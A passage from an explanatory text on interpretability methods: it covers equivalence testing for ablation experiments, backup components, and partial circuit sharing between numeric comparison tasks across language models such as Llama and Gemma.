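For the second possibility, researchers need to decide before the experiment what the smallest effect that matters would be. Suppose that ablating the decimal comparator lowers accuracy on decimals by 40 points. They might decide that a change of 4 points on densities, a tenth as much, is the smallest that would suggest meaningful sharing. If they chose this threshold afterwards, they could too easily pick one that suits the result.

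An ordinary significance test then asks the wrong question. It can fail to find an effect just because there are too few questions, and as Sheng and Fu point out, failing to reject a null hypothesis is not an equivalence test. An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out effects as large as the chosen limit. If $\hat{d}$ is the measured drop, $SE$ its standard error and $\delta$ the limit, the usual version at the 5% level requires both

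$$\frac{\hat{d} + \delta}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\hat{d} - \delta}{SE} < -1.645$$

This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

Suppose the researcher asks 200 density questions. After the ablation, 12 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, so accuracy drops by 1 point. The standard error is about 2.3 points, which gives a 90% confidence interval for the drop of −2.9 to 4.9 points. The effect isn't significant, but a drop of 4 points is still possible, so the researcher can't conclude that density judgement is unaffected. With 1,000 questions and the same rates of change, the interval would be −0.7 to 2.7 points, which would be good evidence that the ablation has little effect on density judgement.

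Accuracy can also stay the same when the comparator is damaged. If the model's preference for "ice" falls from 5 to 1, it still answers "ice". An equivalence test should therefore measure the preference as well as accuracy, with a separate limit on how much the preference can change. It should also include many close pairs, because a weakened comparator would make errors on those sooner.

### Backup components

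An ablation can also leave answers unchanged because other components take over. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which researchers removed most of a model's attention heads with little loss, so a shared comparator could have backups.

Accuracy can also survive an ablation because the ablation missed the components that perform the task. Li and Subramani found that ablating the neuron circuit for the names task, in which the model has to say who received the gift, left accuracy unchanged. Backup neurons are possible, but they may have ablated the wrong kind of component, since their neuron circuits contained only MLP neurons and earlier work had traced the task mainly to attention heads.

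A researcher can look for backups by ablating two sets of neurons together. Suppose that ablating the decimal comparator reduces the preference for the right density answer by 0.1, and ablating a second set reduces it by 1.0. If the two acted independently, ablating both should reduce the preference by about 1.1. If the preference falls by 2.5 instead, the decimal comparator could probably compare densities too, and each set compensated when only the other was ablated.

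Another approach is to hold all later components at their normal activations during the ablation, so they can't compensate, and measure the direct effect on the answer. Patching also helps, because a backup that becomes active when a signal is missing may not react to a signal that is present but wrong. If ablating the decimal comparator has no joint effect and patching it produces no transfer, backups are a weak defense of the shared-circuit hypothesis.

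### Partial sharing, and different models

The two tasks could also share only part of their circuits. For example, they might use the same neurons for some ranges of numbers, or a common core with further neurons for each task. To test for a core, researchers can separately ablate the part shared by both circuits, the part found only for decimals and the part found only for densities. If the core contains a comparator, removing it should impair both tasks but not affect the model's answer to "Lima or Quito?"

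That last control is important. When Li and Subramani divided pairs of circuits this way, using heads and MLP blocks, removing the shared part did the most damage to five of their six tasks, even though the tasks often had nothing obvious in common. Addition was the exception. Removing the parts found only in its circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by 25% on average. Addition therefore seems to have some components of its own even at this coarse level, and comparison might too.

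Some models may also share more circuitry between tasks than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three language circuits of Kisako and colleagues scored 29% to 59% as high as the arithmetic circuit on sums written in digits. In Gemma-2-2B, the range was 5% to 22%. The same experiment would look like partial sharing in Llama and near separation in Gemma.

A double dissociation in Gemma would not rule out a shared circuit in Qwen or Llama. Researchers should report how much sharing they find in each model they test, such as the fraction of the decimal comparator's effect that carries over to densities, because a yes or no would hide differences in degree.
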